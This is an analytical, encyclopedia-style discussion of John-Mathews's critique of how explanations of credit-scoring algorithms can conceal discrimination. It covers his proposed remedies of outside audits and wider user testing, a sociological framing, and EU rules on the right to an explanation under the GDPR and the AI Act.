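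Post-hoc explanations can also help detect discrimination. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* describes a test for an auditor who can see the Shapley explanations of many people. The auditor trains a second model to guess a trait such as gender from each person's explanation alone. If it guesses better than chance, the first model treats men and women differently, even if it approves both at the same rate. A rejected applicant cannot run this test because she sees only her own explanation. The auditor also has to trust that the company produced the explanations honestly. Bordt and colleagues would prefer auditors to test the model directly, for example by comparing its decisions across groups.

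## The two proposed remedies and the paper's reception

Companies that test explanations only for approval may choose ones that hide discrimination. John-Mathews considers making them test for denunciatory power as well, but he points out that an explanation that reveals sexism well on average may still reveal it to some people and not to others. He thinks everyone should be equally able to object, and he proposes two ways to achieve this.

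### Equal capability to denounce

John-Mathews imagines a designer who has discarded the counterfactuals and kept the points table and the Shapley chart. In his results, these two explanations seemed to reveal more to women than to men, and more to people with higher education than to others. He concludes that "the least endowed and the least concerned tend to detect ethical incidents less" and expects inequality to grow as a result.

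The differences he found between groups could easily be due to chance, but the ethical claim doesn't depend on them. It applies whenever people need some skill to read an explanation.

The least endowed and the least concerned pose separate problems, though. Men who overlook sexism in a loan refusal lose nothing, even if women lose possible allies. The argument matters most for women without higher education, who face the discrimination and may be less able to see it in a table of points. John-Mathews reports his results by gender and by education but not by both together, so he gives no figure for these women.

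He also argues that an explanation cannot guarantee that an algorithm is ethical if it reveals an incident only to certain people. This is less convincing, because a sexist bank refuses many women, and one well-founded complaint may be enough to start an investigation. Suppose each rejected woman has only a 5% chance of noticing and complaining, independently of the others. The chance that at least one woman in 100 complains is then

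$$1-0.95^{100}\approx 99.4\%$$

So detection can still be reliable when people's abilities are unequal, provided that someone takes the complaint seriously. Unequal ability is a much bigger problem for individual redress, because the few who complain may get their loans while the others never learn that they had a case.

Equality alone would also be a poor target. Let $D_g(e)$ be the denunciatory power of explanation $e$ among people in group $g$. An explanation that never mentions gender should have a $D_g$ near zero for everybody, which makes it perfectly equal and useless. John-Mathews avoids this only because his imagined designer has already picked the explanation with the most denunciatory power. A safer requirement would be a minimum for every group,

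$$\min_g D_g(e)\ge d$$

but then somebody has to decide how high $d$ should be.

The argument also depends on ethical principles being independent of context, which John-Mathews defends only briefly. He writes that they have "a certain universality and objectivity", and notes that privacy and fair treatment are fundamental rights in various legal traditions. But what counts as unfair treatment varies with context. A doctor is usually right to consider a patient's sex when estimating the risk of a disease, but a bank that considers an applicant's sex when lending is discriminating. Watson, Mökander and Floridi (2024), in *Competing narratives in AI ethics*, defend an approach that gives context a central role in designing and evaluating new technologies.

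John-Mathews can accept all this because he needs only the weaker claim that whether this particular refusal was sexist does not depend on who reads the explanation. A harder problem is that readers disagree about whether a decision is wrong, as Dodge and colleagues found with the use of race. A clearer chart would not give people who consider the decision fair a reason to complain. A designer who measured denunciatory power by complaints would mistake their disagreement for a failure to notice.

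### Outside audits or more user tests

One remedy, which John-Mathews calls un-liberalization, takes the choice of explanation away from companies. Regulators would set a single definition of interpretability for every context. Experts or auditors would then examine the ethics of algorithms without relying on user feedback, so protection against discrimination would no longer depend on whether rejected applicants can understand the explanations they receive.

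However, regulators would have to settle a definition that John-Mathews says researchers had given up on. A fixed definition could also be too rigid, since a format that suits credit scoring may be useless for medical images.

Auditors may not need the definition. To find out whether a model penalises women directly, an auditor can submit the same application twice, once as a woman's and once as a man's, and compare the answers. John-Mathews found the applicant for his experiment in a similar way. If the model discriminates through other inputs, changing the gender entry doesn't change the answer, and the auditor has to compare how men and women fare overall. That requires knowing which applicants are women, which nobody can determine from the German credit records John-Mathews used.

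Another drawback follows from a criticism John-Mathews makes in his thesis, that technical methods against discrimination give power to experts. Auditors are experts too, so although this remedy might protect applicants better, they would have less say in what counts as unfair.

His other remedy is to liberalize further. Companies would still choose which explanations to provide, but designers would count denunciatory power among the qualities an explanation should have. They would simulate ethical incidents, as John-Mathews did, and repeat the test with people of many backgrounds, since reactions may depend on the reader. He calls this multiplication of tests "the price to pay" for avoiding strong regulation.

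That price is high. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an explanation reveals sexism equally well to people with and without higher education, and wants to be able to detect a gap of 10 percentage points in critical comments. It needs four groups, because people at each level of education must see either the sexist refusal or the ordinary one. If about 45% of people comment critically, an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level requires

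$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 4\times 0.45\times 0.55}{0.10^2}\approx 780$$

people per group, or about 3,100 in total. This covers one explanation, one comparison between groups and one kind of discrimination. John-Mathews had 800 people for his entire experiment.

Designers can also simulate only the incidents they think of, so a bias that nobody suspected would go untested. They also work for the company that would receive the complaints. By John-Mathews's own argument, such a company will prefer explanations that keep customers quiet, so it is hard to see why it would volunteer for a test in which a good result means more complaints about its mistakes. A regulator could combine the two remedies by requiring the test and setting a minimum score. John-Mathews presents them as opposites and doesn't discuss combining them, but nothing in his argument rules it out.

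John-Mathews associates regulation and audits with the view that ethics consists of universal principles, laws and norms, and further user testing with the view that ethics is a matter of individual preference, transparency and people's ability to denounce. He does not choose between the two views. His criticism of the empirical turn draws on both, since he wants principles that hold for everyone and that every individual can invoke.

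John-Mathews co-founded Giskard, an AI testing company, in 2021. AI testing is related to his proposal for more tests, but looking for faults in a model is different from checking whether the people the model affects can recognise those faults from an explanation. The preprint does not mention Giskard, so it gives no basis for treating the company as an attempt to carry out either remedy.

### The sociological framing

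In the published abstract, John-Mathews keeps both remedies and adds that he follows a pragmatist programme from science and technology studies, a field that examines how technologies and societies shape each other. Researchers in this tradition often count objects and procedures as "actors" if they affect what happens. John-Mathews gives computational paradigms and testing environments as examples, and says they help form "structural power relations, such as sexism".

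For the bank, this means a routine for comparing explanations can help keep a sexist model in use even if nobody on the staff is sexist. But the experiment does not test this sociological account. An explanation that omits gender can score well on a test, but a person has to decide to omit it, as John-Mathews did for his counterfactuals, and talk of non-human actors should not obscure that person's responsibility.

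A 2022 article by John-Mathews, Dominique Cardon and Christine Balagué makes the framing more concrete, although it is about fair algorithms in general. They borrow the French sociologist Luc Boltanski's distinction between "reality" and the "world". Reality is the social order that institutions keep stable through categories such as gender or occupation. The world is everything that happens, including whatever these categories leave out. Most criticism of unfair algorithms relies on reality in this sense, for example when critics show that a bank approves fewer women than men.

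The three authors compare the German credit data from the loan experiment with data from Chinese loan applications. The German data describes borrowers mostly in familiar categories, while the Chinese data includes shopping orders, call histories, app use, location traces and social media posts. Users of the Chinese data reported that the extra detail made lending fairer to poorer and less educated applicants. But when a model learns from thousands of such traces, even its designers may be unable to say in ordinary terms what a decision depended on, so a rejected applicant has little to criticise. Following Boltanski, the authors call this a complex form of domination, in which experts keep changing how they assess people faster than critics can respond.

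They propose a "critical space" alongside the algorithm, where users, data scientists, ethicists and others would change the inputs, watch how the decisions change and look for patterns worth naming. In their invented example, a recruitment algorithm favours candidates who smile in video interviews, but those who also shop impulsively turn out to be poor employees. The participants would then debate whether an employer may use such a category. Like an audit, this would open the algorithm to outsiders, but experts would not decide alone what is unfair. They acknowledge that their approach is mainly speculative. It also depends on then-experimental tools for exploring complex models.

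The article is also partly at odds with the preprint. According to the article, people have to work out what a fair distribution is in particular situations, while the preprint stresses universal principles. The two are compatible if "universal" means only "independent of the reader". John-Mathews and Cardon (2023) continued this theme in *The Crisis of Social Categories in the Age of AI*, which describes how critics now regard the established categories of older statistics as rigid and abstract.

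### Explanations in European law

John-Mathews's regulatory remedy requires, among other things, external rules on explanations, and such rules have developed in the European Union (EU) since he wrote. One important ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), concerns a woman who could not get a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It also sent her a score that indicated very good credit, although it had actually profiled her as not creditworthy.

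The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The Court interpreted this as a genuine right to an explanation. The main purpose of that right is to let people give their view of a decision and contest it. A bank that chose an explanation because it discouraged customers from contesting refusals would work against that purpose.

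An expert for the court in Vienna had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the personal data it used (including her sex), the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different people receive the same value. John-Mathews's points table contains almost exactly this information. But the Court of Justice held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation, because people need something concise and intelligible. A simple points table might still be acceptable, since the Court objected to complexity rather than to the use of numbers.

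The Court of Justice of the European Union was more favourable to counterfactual information. According to its press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far a change in their data would have altered the result. The Court accepted counterfactuals without requiring them or declaring them sufficient.

The explanation must also let people understand which of their data the company used, and how. A bank that used gender but mentioned only the size and length of the loan would probably fail this requirement, because the applicant would not learn how her gender affected the decision. This is an inference, as the Austrian case was not decided on such an omission. But the Court's wording also covers "Had you been a man, the bank would have accepted", because it refers to changes in the data "taken into account" without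 limiting these to data the applicant can change.

The ruling gives public authorities some of an auditor's work. A company that invokes trade secrets must show the disputed information to a supervisory authority or court, which decides how much the customer may see. But the customer still has to ask for an explanation, understand it and contest the decision. The Court has set a standard for explanations but has not ended the dependence on individual recipients, as John-Mathews wanted regulators to do.

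The EU's AI Act adds another right to an explanation. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it covers decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk AI system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person affected considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Leaseurope, which represents the leasing industry, notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. In lending, it should therefore matter most when a human makes the final decision, because the GDPR right at issue in the Austrian case concerns decisions based solely on automated processing.

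Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but its practical effect is uncertain until late 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the AI Act's timetable, but the amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date and does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, however, the rules that classify systems such as credit scoring as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027. Until then, a bank could argue that its system is not yet legally high-risk and that Article 86 does not cover it.

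EU lawmakers said they made the changes partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. This illustrates the difficulty with John-Mathews's regulatory remedy, because auditors can do little until someone specifies what they should check. The same law makes one kind of check easier by letting companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the new provision does not oblige companies to look for bias.

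BEUC (2026), a European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, insists that the explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 does not require companies to test whether the explanations do this, so companies need not produce the kind of evidence that John-Mathews's other remedy would provide.

### Citations and related work

The paper's visible influence on other research is modest. RePEc, a bibliographic index that covers mainly economics, lists six works that cite it, including John-Mathews's own article with Cardon and Balagué. In that article, the three cite the paper to support the claim that techniques for making algorithms fairer neglect context and have side effects. His experiment only weakly supports this claim, because he compared explanations and did not test any technique for correcting an algorithm.

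Of the other five works, two are bibliometric reviews, which map the literature on a subject, and one of these is about explainable AI in finance. The remaining three are an ethical framework for language-processing systems, a study of how job candidates present themselves in AI video interviews, and an analysis of income distribution in Brazil that uses Shapley values. Judging by their titles, none of the five is mainly about explanations that hide discrimination.

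RePEc probably misses many citations in computer science and philosophy, so its count of six is a minimum. Nobody appears to have published a replication of the experiment or a direct rebuttal, although either would be easy to overlook.

In a related criticism, *Making Power Explicable in AI*, Jin, Zheng and Hamarneh (2025) use four empirical cases to argue that explainable AI has been an ineffective way of putting ethics into practice. They trace the problem to power in AI development, which they want to redirect. On their diagnosis, better user tests would not be enough, because the people who now choose the tests would still be in charge.
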